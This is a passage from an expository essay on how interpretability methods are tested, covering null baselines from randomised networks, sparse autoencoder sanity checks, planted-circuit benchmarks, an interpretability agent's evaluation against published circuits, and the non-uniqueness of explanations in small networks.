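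Plain gradients, which measure how much the answer would change if each pixel changed slightly, passed both tests. So did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Adebayo and colleagues showed where the edges come from in a network with a single layer. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which neighbouring units are active, and that pattern stays the same across a uniform patch of the image and changes at an edge, whatever the weights are.

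Integrated gradients, another popular method, passes or fails depending on whether the comparison includes the sign of each pixel's influence, meaning whether the pixel counted for or against the answer. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the bird classifier's layers, the outline of the bird stayed visible in the map for many stages, and the ranking of pixels by size of influence stayed similar. When they included the sign, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately. The outline survives because the method roughly multiplies the gradient by the pixel's own value, so a black background scores zero under any weights.

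### Was the test fair?

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports the main result. It tested eight methods, and every one that leaves the gradients unmodified produced different maps after the weights were randomised. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes what that result implies. Most test photographs have one main object, so a map of the edges and a map of what matters to the classifier highlight much the same pixels. A method may look insensitive to randomisation for that reason alone.

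The researchers therefore built images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. In this test, the maps highlighted the object each network was trained to name, and they differed visibly from the maps of a random network. Both guided backpropagation and plain gradients passed, and the researchers saw no reason to prefer either method based on such checks.

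The two findings are compatible. A guided backpropagation map of a single bird is poor evidence about the classifier, because a random network gives nearly the same map. But the method does respond to learned weights on images with two objects. The original test is therefore a better reason to distrust particular maps than to reject the method, and a standard that adopted the test would have to specify the images as well as the procedure.

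### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

SAE features number in the tens of thousands or more, so researchers use language models to describe and grade them. One model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a short description. A model then receives the description and new passages with some words marked, and judges whether the marked words activate the feature. Researchers report the result as an automatic interpretability score, where 0.5 is what guessing would score and 1 is perfect.

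Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, computed these scores for Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models, on the same models as they were before training, and on models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. As a control, they also gave a trained model noise as input, using a new random vector for every occurrence of a word.

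In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped at every layer examined, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones. Earlier work on single-layer networks had also found a clear difference between the two, so the scores seem to get worse at separating trained from random networks as models get larger.

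The high scores can be accurate, because a random network still passes on information about which word it has received. An SAE can therefore find a feature that is active only on "bridge", and a language model can describe that feature correctly. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different words. The spread increased from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later layers held more abstract features, but stayed low in random ones. They call this measure preliminary, but it distinguished trained networks from random ones, which the usual score did not.

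The right null baseline depends on the claim. A random network is the right baseline for the claim that a model has learned a concept. The noise control is a better comparison for the weaker claim that a concept can be read from the model's activity, because even a random network's activity contains information about its input. The difference between trained and random networks may also depend on the kind of data. Heap and colleagues cite work in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. They suggest that single words already carry meaning, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not appear so directly in the input.

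### Freezing parts of the SAE

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE rather than the language model. An SAE has an encoder, which computes which features are active, and a decoder, which holds a direction for each feature and adds up the active ones to rebuild the model's activity. The team trained SAEs with a decoder fixed at random directions, SAEs with a randomly fixed encoder, and "soft-frozen" SAEs whose decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

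According to their abstract, these baselines match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for automatic interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. In the editing test, the researchers transfer feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model then places Paris in Japan but still says its people speak French.

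The close matches come mainly from the soft-frozen version, which is a weak null baseline. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction held at a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point, so training can still change it substantially. The fully frozen versions did worse. In one SAE design, the trained version explained 85% of the variance in the model's activations, compared with 58% with a random decoder and 60% with a random encoder. On causal editing, the fully frozen versions scored between 0.57 and 0.63, while trained SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

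Concept detection is the exception. At one setting, SAEs with a random decoder scored 0.70, the same as fully trained ones, and those with a random encoder scored 0.65. This test picks the best feature for a concept out of 73,728, so it has the same weakness as the search through 200 irrelevant facts about the lender's applicants. Reconstruction and causal editing both separate trained SAEs from those with a fully random encoder or decoder, which is a better result for these two tests than the abstract suggests. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and say that a new design would have stronger evidence in its favour if it clearly beat the frozen baselines.

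### Changing only the random seed

Korznikov and colleagues chose the soft-frozen version because they had noticed that an SAE's loss levels off early in training, while its feature directions are still near their random starting points. If that is typical, SAEs with different starting points should learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, where they trained SAEs on the same model and data and changed only the random seed that sets the initial weights. When they trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on part of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, only about 30% of the features recurred across seeds.

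This is a test of stability, since there is presumably something in Llama 3 to find, but a null baseline is still useful. Two sets of unrelated random directions would share almost no features, so a 30% overlap is strong evidence that the SAEs are responding to something in the model. The other 70% may include both artefacts of the starting point and real patterns that only one dictionary happened to include, and a second seed does not distinguish between them.

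The distinction may not matter much in practice. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) want to use interpretability to detect faulty reasoning behind plausible outputs, which they argue requires methods to identify the same mechanisms from one run to the next. A developer who monitors a model through one SAE feature would at least want to know whether that feature reappears under another seed. Circuits can also change when researchers resample the data.

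### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found brain activity related to the photographs, because it tested many locations without correcting for their number. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, applied to 10,000 locations with no real signal, will produce about 500 false alarms.

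In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues follow the example of the dead salmon study. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a randomly initialised version of BERT, an early language model from Google, and found internal activity that correlated with whether a review was positive. The usual correction for multiple tests would remove those correlations. They also found that a probe trained on the random network's activity predicted sentiment better than chance, a result the correction would not remove.

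They propose that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. A clinical trial reports how large an effect is, how uncertain the figure is and what would have happened without the drug. An interpretability paper should likewise state what it is trying to explain and which kinds of explanation it considered, report how much the result varies, and compare it with alternatives. The test they describe for the last of these runs as follows:

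1. Choose a score for the explanation, such as a probe's accuracy on new sentences.
2. Choose a way of building null networks that keeps the architecture but destroys the mechanism in question. Researchers can randomise every weight or only one block of layers, or use a partly trained version of the model. They can also shuffle the labels.
3. Run the complete analysis on the real network and record the score.
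4. Run the same analysis on each of B null networks.
5. Count how many null networks score at least as high as the real one, and compute p = (1 + count) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 null networks match or beat the real one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 null networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

The researchers tried this on three probing tasks, each with 100 null networks. On film reviews, probes beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from the random ones at any layer. On part-of-speech identification, only the middle layers passed the test. The third task repeated part of the work on geography in language models, using a small Pythia model. The researchers kept the word embeddings (the vectors that represent each word on entry) and randomised everything after them.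 The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in where places lie. After the random layers the figure fell to about 38%, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better than that. The trained layers therefore contribute some of the model's geographic information, but much of it is already in the word embeddings.

A test of this kind can fail even when the information is present, because it measures what training added. BERT's activity contains information about sentiment, but so does a random network's, because "dreadful" remains recognisable after passing through random layers.

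### What a pass leaves open

Null tests do not rank the explanations that pass them. If a researcher shuffles the lender's decisions 99 times, the false district explanation and the true income explanation will both score far better on the real decisions than on any shuffle, so both get p = 1/100. The false explanation passes because district is related to the decisions, and the null hypothesis was only that nothing is related to them.

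A method can pass the weight test without explaining the network. One that drew a random pattern of pixels, using the network's weights as its seed, would pass perfectly, because its maps would change completely whenever the weights did. More realistic methods may also pass for a poor reason. *Investigating sanity checks* raises the possibility that random weights make a network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier, in which case a map could change because of the noise.

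Researchers sometimes conclude too much when a method passes a randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which introduces an image classifier with built-in saliency maps, reports that the maps change greatly when the weights are randomised. The paper says this suggests that the highlighted regions are what the model really sees. The result does rule out the possibility that the maps merely detect edges in the image, but it doesn't show that they highlight the right regions.

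When several respectable methods get the same score, the score doesn't show which is best. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and most rare, and trained four SAE designs on it. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but one recovered 43% of the features and the others between 7% and 9%.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls correcting such false findings a low bar. Its larger concern is that several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well, a problem that comparison with random networks does not address.

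### An easy part of a standard?

The null test requires less prior agreement than any other measure in this field. Researchers can use it without knowing the correct explanation or deciding what explanations are for, and those who disagree about both can still accept that a method should not report learned behaviour in a network that has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues' weight test has also spread without any standards body requiring it. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, devotes a section to randomisation tests, and *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) applies the weight test to its own new attribution method.

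The details of a null test would be harder to agree on. Integrated gradients passes or fails depending on whether the sign of its attributions counts, and guided backpropagation depending on which images are used. The choice of null network can also decide the result in advance. The salmon paper lists one option that takes little compute, a random rotation of the model's internal activity. A linear probe can learn the rotated directions and score just as well, so every null would tie with the real network and every such probe would fail. The same rotation is a reasonable test for a method that interprets individual neurons.

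Nulls also differ in how much compute they need. Some take no more than one run of the network, and according to the salmon paper, nulls for methods applied to a finished model should need little compute. But a new SAE has to be trained for every null. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end processor for each SAE, so 20 nulls would take about 240 hours for one layer of a small model.

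This makes a reporting rule more realistic than a pass mark. Researchers would run their whole analysis on at least one null network suited to the claim, say how they built it, and report its score beside the real network's. They could reserve the formal test, which uses 20 or more nulls, for methods that take little compute. Readers of the geography experiment would see the 38% from random layers next to the trained model's figure, and could judge how much the training had added.

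## Ground truth: testing methods on models whose workings are known

A null baseline catches a method that reports a mechanism where there is none, but it does not show whether a method can find the right mechanism. The false explanation of the lender's refusals passed the null test as easily as the true one. To check whether a method finds the right mechanism, researchers need a ground truth, which is a correct explanation they know independently of the method. They can get one by designing the data, building the mechanism into a network's weights, or reusing earlier researchers' findings.

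| Source of the correct explanation | What researchers know | What they have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Designed data | Which parts of the input determine the right answer | The model uses those parts |
| A mechanism built into the weights | Which parts of the network do the computation | Methods that work on this network also work on ordinary ones |
| Published human findings | What earlier researchers concluded about an ordinary network | The conclusions are right and complete, and the system under test had not memorised them |

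### Designing the data

A researcher who makes the images can decide what determines their labels. For one dataset, researchers pasted objects such as dogs into photographs of rooms, then trained one classifier to name the object and another to name the room. An explanation should highlight the dog for the object classifier and the surroundings for the room classifier. *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026) reviews sixteen designs of this kind (SAIG is the paper's abbreviation for synthetic ground truth). In twelve of them, the correct explanation is just the location of whatever decides the label. In a few others, it includes more than location. For example, in one design the label depends on whether a circle is larger than a square, so the circle's pixels should count towards one answer and the square's pixels against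 it.

Such a design establishes which features of the data determine the right answer, but not which features the model uses. DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, has a catalogue of ways to evaluate explanations that states the assumption linking the two, which is that a model that predicts accurately must be using the intended features. The catalogue also notes that models can instead pick up accidental correlations or find a valid route to the answer that nobody had in mind.

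Suppose a researcher labels the 100 applicants using the invented lender's rule, trains a new model on them, and treats income as the correct explanation of the model's decisions. A model that used only the district would get 95 of the 100 right, and the researcher would then mark a correct explanation of that model ("it uses the district") as wrong. The researcher can prevent this by assigning the districts by coin toss before training. A model that ignored income could then do no better than chance on new applicants, so high accuracy would show that the model uses income.

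One precaution in the catalogue is to test explanations only on inputs that the model classifies correctly and confidently. This removes the model's obvious failures, but the district model would still pass the check on 95 applicants.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) takes more care to establish what the model uses. The dataset has 50 species of artificial bird, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail, in 50,000 training images and 500 test images. Because a computer draws the birds, researchers can produce the same picture without the beak instead of covering it with a grey square. The training data also includes birds with missing parts, and when a bird could belong to several species, all of them are treated as correct. The classifier has therefore been trained on incomplete birds, which answers the objection that removal tests give a model unfamiliar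 inputs.

Even so, the design does not determine which parts a classifier uses. Suppose one species is the only one with both a curved beak and a striped tail, and also the only one with both blue wings and webbed feet. A perfect classifier could rely on either pair. One score in *FunnyBirds* compares an explanation with every set of parts sufficient to identify the species and counts the best match. An explanation that names the beak and tail would get full marks even if the classifier used only the wings and feet.

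For this reason Hesse and colleagues also remove each part in turn, record how far the classifier's score for the right species falls, and treat the fall as the part's true importance. This does test the classifier, but it assumes that the classifier handles each part separately, which they concede may not be true. A classifier that used both pairs in the example would hardly react to the loss of the beak, since the wings and feet would still identify the bird. This is the only one of the sixteen designs in the review that gets its ground truth by intervening on the input, so it is a removal metric that uses much better images.

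Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. The methods were fairly good at finding the important parts but poor at ranking them, and which methods did better changed from one network to another. For integrated gradients, ignoring the sign, which shows whether a pixel counted for or against a species, made it slightly easier to find all the relevant parts but harder to tell which species they supported. The sign therefore matters here, as it did in the randomisation tests.

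Hesse and colleagues tested ProtoPNet, a classifier that explains its answers by matching patches of a picture with typical patches from its training images. In 490 of 1,000 matches, the two patches had no bird part in common. About a quarter of the patches from the test images contained no bird part. They could count these cases automatically because they knew where every bird part was.

### Sixteen benchmarks, many winners

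Researchers built these datasets, which have known correct answers, partly to resolve disagreements between attribution methods. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compared the winners across the sixteen designs and found no consensus on which method is best. They attribute this to differences in models and data, and note that most of the designs appeared without a proper comparison with earlier ones.

The review also finds that some methods never rank first, and suggests that they may be unreliable. This is weak evidence, because the sixteen studies tested 32 methods. If each study has one winner, at least half the methods can never rank first. Thirteen of the 32 were tested in only one study.

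The benchmarks can disagree without being wrong because they test different abilities. One scores how well a method locates a pasted dog, and another scores whether it gives each shape the exact share of importance. A method may be good at only one of these, so a standard that called for "a synthetic benchmark" without naming it would let a developer pick the one on which its method scores best.

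### Compiling a program into a network

To know the mechanism itself, a researcher can write it instead of training a network and guessing what it learned. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a tool that compiles a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. One such program produced the network that computes the running share of "x" in a string, on which the choice of ablation changed the apparent circuit.

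The drawback is that compiled networks are unlike ordinary ones. Most of their weights and internal activity are zero (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024). They also lack the overlapping directions in which ordinary networks seem to store several features, making those features hard to separate. The same paper, *InterpBench*, compares the weights of one layer in different networks that compute the share of "x". The KL divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ, was 6.87 between the compiled network's weights and those of an ordinarily trained network, where 0 would mean identical distributions. *Tracr* lists realism among its limitations and says that researchers will probably never compile a full language model.

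### Training a network to follow a program

Gupta and colleagues therefore use the compiled program as a teacher for a second network, which they train by gradient descent like any other. Their procedure is called strict interchange intervention training. Take a program that reads a string of brackets and returns the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing ones. The training works as follows:

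1. Match each step of the program to a part of the new network, such as an attention head. The new network has more parts than the program needs, and the remaining ones are spare.
2. Draw two inputs, a base and a source. Let the base be "(()(", for which the right answer is 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5, and the source "))()", for which it is 1/4 − 3/4 = −0.5.
3. Pick a step of the program, say the share of closing brackets. Run the program on the base, but give this step its value from the source. The program now returns 3/4 − 3/4 = 0. Make the same swap in the matching part of the network, and adjust the weights to bring its output closer to 0.
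4. Pick a spare part of the network and overwrite its activity with its activity on the source. Adjust the weights so that the network still returns 0.5.
5. Run the network on the base without interference, and adjust the weights towards the right answer, again 0.5.
6. Repeat with other inputs and parts.

The swap in step 3 is a demanding test because the expected answer, 0, is wrong for both strings. A network can return 0 only if it computes the share of closing brackets in the assigned place and then uses that share as the program does.

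Step 4 makes the training strict. An older version of the method omits it, so spare parts can influence the answer even when the matched parts respond correctly to every swap. When Gupta and colleagues trained networks with the older version, overwriting the spare parts often changed the output. They trained the sixteen main networks of their benchmark with step 4 until these passed all the swaps on held-out inputs, for both matched and spare parts. In later measurements on these networks, overwriting any one spare part changed at most 9% of outputs, and usually none. The weights are also much closer to those of the ordinarily trained network, at a distance of 0.16 instead of 6.87.

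Of the 86 networks in the full collection, 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified version of the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for the Mary and John sentences.

### Is the planted circuit really the circuit?

Gupta and colleagues then tested their sixteen networks with ablations they had not used in training. Replacing a single spare part's activity with its average had almost no effect, but setting it to zero sometimes had a large one. In the bracket network, zeroing a typical spare part changed the answer by at least 0.05 on 75% of inputs.

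A likely reason is that the training only requires a part outside the planted circuit not to vary in ways that affect the answer. The part can still add the same amount every time, and the rest of the network can come to depend on that amount. Only zero ablation removes it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, or that the result may only confirm the common view that zero ablation is unreliable.

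They also replaced all the spare parts with averages at once, which is the usual faithfulness test for a circuit. On the fourteen classification tasks, the networks still gave the right answer on 63% to 100% of inputs. The bracket network was right on 52.5%. The network for the share of "x" was never within 0.05 of the right answer, and was within 0.25 on 84% of inputs, a generous margin for a number between 0 and 1. If the spare parts were constant, replacing them with averages should have made almost no difference. Presumably each has a small influence that training did not remove, and these influences add up when the researchers replace many parts together. For most of the networks they added later, Gupta and colleagues overwrote a random half of the spare parts at each step, to stop some from standing in for others.

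This matters for faithfulness metrics as much as for the benchmark, because a standard faithfulness test would reject some of these circuits even though researchers deliberately built them into the networks.

The ground truth is also limited in detail. The benchmark fixes which attention head does which step but does not constrain how the head does it internally, so there is no correct answer against which to check an explanation of what happens inside the head. In the Mary and John network, each step corresponds to a whole layer.

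### How the search methods scored

Gupta and colleagues ran five circuit-search methods on the sixteen networks. Four were the methods that Geng and colleagues tested, and the fifth was Node SP, which learns which components to keep. Each method ranks the connections by priority, and Gupta and colleagues measured how well this ranking separates the connections in the planted circuit from the rest. They used the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

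ACDC performed slightly better. The second column of the table gives the chance that a randomly drawn ACDC score is higher than a randomly drawn score for the other method, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means neither method has an advantage.

| ACDC against | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Node SP | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.10 |
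| Edge-SP | 0.54 | 0.03 |

On planted circuits, where the ground truth is known, ACDC was clearly better than Node SP. An earlier study had found the two methods about equally good, but it compared them mainly on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand. ACDC's lead over Edge-SP is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice.

Plain EAP did worst, but this may be due to the benchmark. EAP relies on gradients, and Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their networks, possibly because training had continued until the networks passed every swap. In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, plain EAP had matched EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, which was trained in the ordinary way. The two results are not strictly comparable, because a circuit can be faithful without being the true one. Still, a researcher who tested EAP only on the planted networks might have rejected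 a method that works well on GPT-2 small.

### Borrowing answers from earlier research

Many researchers would rather test methods on ordinary networks, where nobody has planted anything, by treating a published analysis as the correct answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used six published circuit analyses this way to test an AI agent built on the language model Claude Opus 4.1. Two of the analyses concern sentences of the Mary and John kind, one in GPT-2 small and the other in a Pythia model. The other four explain how language models complete a range of years, form acronyms, name the colours of objects and keep track of which object is in which box. The circuits have between 8 and 64 attention heads, and one also includes four layers of another type.

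The agent received a list of the components in each circuit and had to work out what each one did. It could see which words an attention head attends to, translate internal activity into the words it favours, and replace a component's activity with its activity on another sentence. It proposed several hypotheses, tested and revised them, and decided when to stop. On average, this took 4.5 rounds and about 14 experiments or look-ups per component. Claude then grouped the components by function. Another language model, GPT-5, compared each of the agent's explanations with the published ones and picked the closest.

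The agent did fairly well by this measure, though rarely perfectly. So did a much simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and explained each component in one go. Haklay and colleagues then examined what the scores meant.

Some of the published answers were doubtful. An earlier paper describes one head in the Pythia model as a "previous-token head", which attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this accurately would lose marks. The researchers found similar problems in the analysis of objects in boxes, where several heads did not consistently play their reported roles.

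Claude had also memorised at least one of the answers. When the researchers asked it about the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 small, without giving it any experimental results, it listed the heads by number and described their functions. GPT-5 also showed signs of knowing the paper, so the judge may have remembered it too. Claude's memorisation was not obvious from its work, because it never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the paper's terminology, and made mistakes in its answers. On the task with objects in boxes, Claude did not seem to remember the paper but could guess a similar mechanism from the task alone.

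To find out how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with a shuffled version of them. Scores on the Mary and John task hardly changed until the shuffled version made up more than 70% of the mixture, then dropped sharply. The agent therefore depended on the evidence to some extent, but it may have scored well at lower noise levels either because it remembered the answer or because it could still see the pattern through the noise. A task published after the model's training would separate these two explanations more cleanly.

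A score for the final answer also doesn't measure how a system reached it. The agent tested its ideas on new sentences, including one in which a company sends a proposal to its client instead of one person giving another a drink. The simpler system could not test anything. Both get the same score if they match the published answer, but someone studying an unexplained network would surely prefer the system that checks its hypotheses.

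Haklay and colleagues propose a partial substitute that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly affect the model's predictions. They measured the effect of swapping each pair of heads in a circuit, then checked whether the heads in each proposed group were more interchangeable with one another than with heads in other groups. On their scale from −1 to 1, random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18 on five tasks, and the groups published by human researchers scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07.

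The human groupings beat chance on every task, so the published analyses have some support that does not depend on anyone's judgement. That support is weak for the colours of objects, where the groupings score only 0.02. The swap test also does not check the descriptions, so a system could group the right heads together and be wrong about what they do.

A more basic problem with taking the answers from published research is that the agent used the same kinds of experiment as the human researchers, so both could miss the same things and still agree. Gupta and colleagues checked the published Mary and John circuit and found that some components outside it have more effect on GPT-2 small's answers than some inside. The published analysis is good research, but it is also one of the explanations that researchers need ground truth to test.

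### What a failure proves

The case for testing interpretability methods on models whose workings are known depends on inferring that a method is unreliable if it fails on such a model, and that researchers can trust it on models nobody understands if it succeeds.

Neuroscience has a well-known precedent for judging methods by their failures. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the belief that neuroscience mainly lacks data by applying popular methods for analysing brain data to a classic computer chip. Engineers understand the chip at every level, and the researchers could run any experiment on it. According to *A dynamical perspective*, a later paper on gene activity in single cells, Jonas and Kording could not produce a satisfying explanation of how the chip worked. They did not lack data, so the result counts against the methods.

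A method that fails on a chip might still suit a brain, because engineers design chips with separate modules and exact timing. Similarly, EAP's poor score may come from the unusually small gradients in the planted networks. Failure on a known model is therefore strong evidence against a method only when that model is easier than the real one in every way that matters to the method. If the known model is merely different, researchers have to find out why the method failed before they reject it.

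### What a success proves

A method's success on these models is weaker evidence than its failure, because planted mechanisms are simpler than learned ones and may also be cleaner, with each step in its own place and little else going on. Every network in *InterpBench* does one small task, while a language model does many tasks with the same weights. Gupta and colleagues left SAEs, one of the most widely used methods in the field, out of their evaluation because their networks have too few features for a meaningful test.

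There is direct evidence that circuits are easier to find in cleaner networks. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on the compiled networks and on the trained ones that follow the same programs. ACDC identified the circuit's components at least as well in the compiled version on almost every task, and its connections at least as well on all but five. A researcher who had tested ACDC only on compiled networks would have overestimated it, and the difference between these networks and a large language model is much bigger.

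Realism is also hard to combine with certainty about a model's mechanism. If researchers train a model in the ordinary way, they cannot be sure that it learned the mechanism they expected. If they force it to learn a particular mechanism, the forcing or the mechanism itself may make it unlike ordinary models. A small comparison in *InterpBench* hints at this trade-off. Gupta and colleagues removed the components that ACDC labelled irrelevant and measured how accuracy changed. The changes in ordinarily trained networks had a correlation of 0.57 with those in compiled networks, 0.80 with those in strictly trained networks and 0.86 with those in networks trained by the older, looser method. The networks with the less certain circuits therefore behaved slightly more like ordinary ones. However, the figures cover only five tasks, and Gupta and colleagues warn against reading much into the difference.

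One can still defend planted circuits as a research programme. Someone who doubts an explanation can always raise another objection unless the circuit was planted, in which case the remaining doubt is whether the model is realistic enough. Researchers can work on that by giving each network several tasks or by planting mechanisms at a finer scale. This seems to me the right place to direct effort, but it does not make today's scores transferable.

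Gupta and colleagues make a more modest claim for their benchmark. They call it a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method that cannot find a circuit in these small networks will not give faithful results in a large language model. An easy test can be worth running even if passing it means little. Suppose that 50 of 100 methods would work on real language models. Because the test is easy, 48 of these good methods pass, but so do 30 of the bad ones. Of the 22 methods that fail, 20 are bad, so failing is strong evidence against a method.

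| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50 methods that work on real models | 48 | 2 |
| 50 methods that do not | 30 | 20 |

Of the 78 methods that pass, 48 are good, or about 62%, which is only a little better than the 50% the researchers started with. Of the 22 that fail, only 2 are good, or about 9%. Failing the test is therefore much stronger evidence about a method than passing it. Suppose, though, that the planted networks have a quirk, such as tiny gradients, so that 20 of the good methods fail too. Then 30 good and 30 bad methods pass, 20 good and 20 bad ones fail, and neither result is evidence of whether a method is good.

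### Known models in a standard

A standard could use known models to screen out bad methods if it guards against such quirks. The simplest safeguard is to test methods on networks built in different ways, for example compiled, strictly trained and more loosely trained versions of the same program. If a method fails on all of them, the method itself is probably at fault, but if it fails on only one, that network is worth examining more closely.

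The builders of a planted network would also have to report how much its spare parts affect the output, under more than one ablation and with many parts replaced at once. Without those figures, nobody could distinguish a method that missed the planted circuit from one that correctly found a part the builders wrongly thought was idle. Researchers can also plant decision rules, as in the Pando benchmark, or a hidden objective in a full language model, but they then usually don't know which internal parts produce the planted behaviour.

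Answers borrowed from published analyses are the least suitable for a pass mark, because an agent can lose marks for correcting a mistake in the analysis. They are still useful for finding disagreements worth investigating, such as the head that attends to the previous token only 42% of the time. Tests of agents built on language models would need unpublished circuits, since Claude could list the heads in the Mary and John circuit without running an experiment.

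## Whether a model has one correct explanation

Haklay and colleagues' agent lost marks whenever its account of a component differed from the published one. Marking of this kind assumes that the answer key holds the only correct explanation. A sceptic can attack the assumption as follows:

1. Several incompatible explanations of the same model can meet every accepted criterion.
2. Researchers have nothing except those criteria to judge explanations by.
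3. So nobody can mark a method wrong for returning an explanation that differs from the answer key, as long as it meets the criteria too.

### Searching small networks exhaustively

The best evidence for the first premise comes from networks so small that researchers can check every candidate explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. They kept the network and the criteria fixed, so any differences between explanations could not come from a new random seed, as they can with SAEs.

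They first searched for circuits by running every sub-network with the rest of the network deleted and keeping those that got every answer right. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value always matched the neuron's activity. One network had 85 circuits with an average of 536 consistent labellings each, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm. They took a formula for XOR, picked neurons that might hold its intermediate values, and overwrote those neurons with their values from another input. Each such choice of neurons passed if the output always changed as the formula predicted. They tried only two formulas on this network and found 159 choices that passed, including some for each formula.

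A neuron in a second XOR network shows why so many labellings are possible. It was most active when both inputs were 0, less active when one was 1, and least active when both were 1. A researcher who counts only the highest level as "on" would conclude that the neuron detects when neither input is 1, while one who counts the top two levels would conclude that it detects when the inputs are not both 1. The choice also changes how the neurons that follow are interpreted.

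The count is partly inflated, though. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 labellings of one circuit in the second network, which fall into six groups of four. Labellings within a group use the same cut-off for every neuron, so they agree on every input and differ only on combinations of signals that no input produces. A researcher could force such a combination to see which labelling was right, but the criterion doesn't require this test.

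The search that starts from algorithms was more selective. On the second network, Méloux and colleagues tested all 56 XOR formulas up to a certain length, and only four passed. Two of these are the same formula with the names 0 and 1 exchanged: "at least one input is 1, but not both", and "it is not the case that both are 1 or neither is". The other two add a redundant step, which checks again that at least one input is 1. In all twelve placements that passed, "both inputs are 1" is in the same neuron. Ignoring naming and redundancy leaves one algorithm, though one of its steps can be in either of two neurons.

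Larger networks had many more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these counts, at least up to four gates. A language model is much larger than these networks but also performs many more tasks, so it is hard to say which effect would be larger. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. They could not search the earlier layers, so the total is unknown.

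### Two networks that compute the same function

Suppose a puzzle shows two pairs of shapes, and each shape is a circle or a square. The answer is "yes" if the shapes match within both pairs or within neither, and "no" otherwise. The two networks below both solve this puzzle perfectly. They are adapted from a pair of circuits in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025).

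Network A has one unit that represents whether the first pair of shapes matches and another that represents whether the second pair matches, and the network compares the two. Network B also has a unit that represents whether the first pair matches, but never uses it. Its other unit computes the answer from all four shapes in a single step, and the output copies that unit.

| Experiment | Network A | Network B |
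|---|---|---|
| Run all 16 possible inputs | All correct | All correct |
| Probe for "the first pair matches" | Present | Present |
| Reverse the unit for the first pair | Answer changes | Answer stays the same |

Only the last experiment distinguishes the two networks. Given two circles and two squares, both networks answer "yes". If we then overwrite the unit for the first pair with the value it takes when that pair is a circle and a square, Network A compares "differs" with "matches" and answers "no", while Network B still answers "yes".

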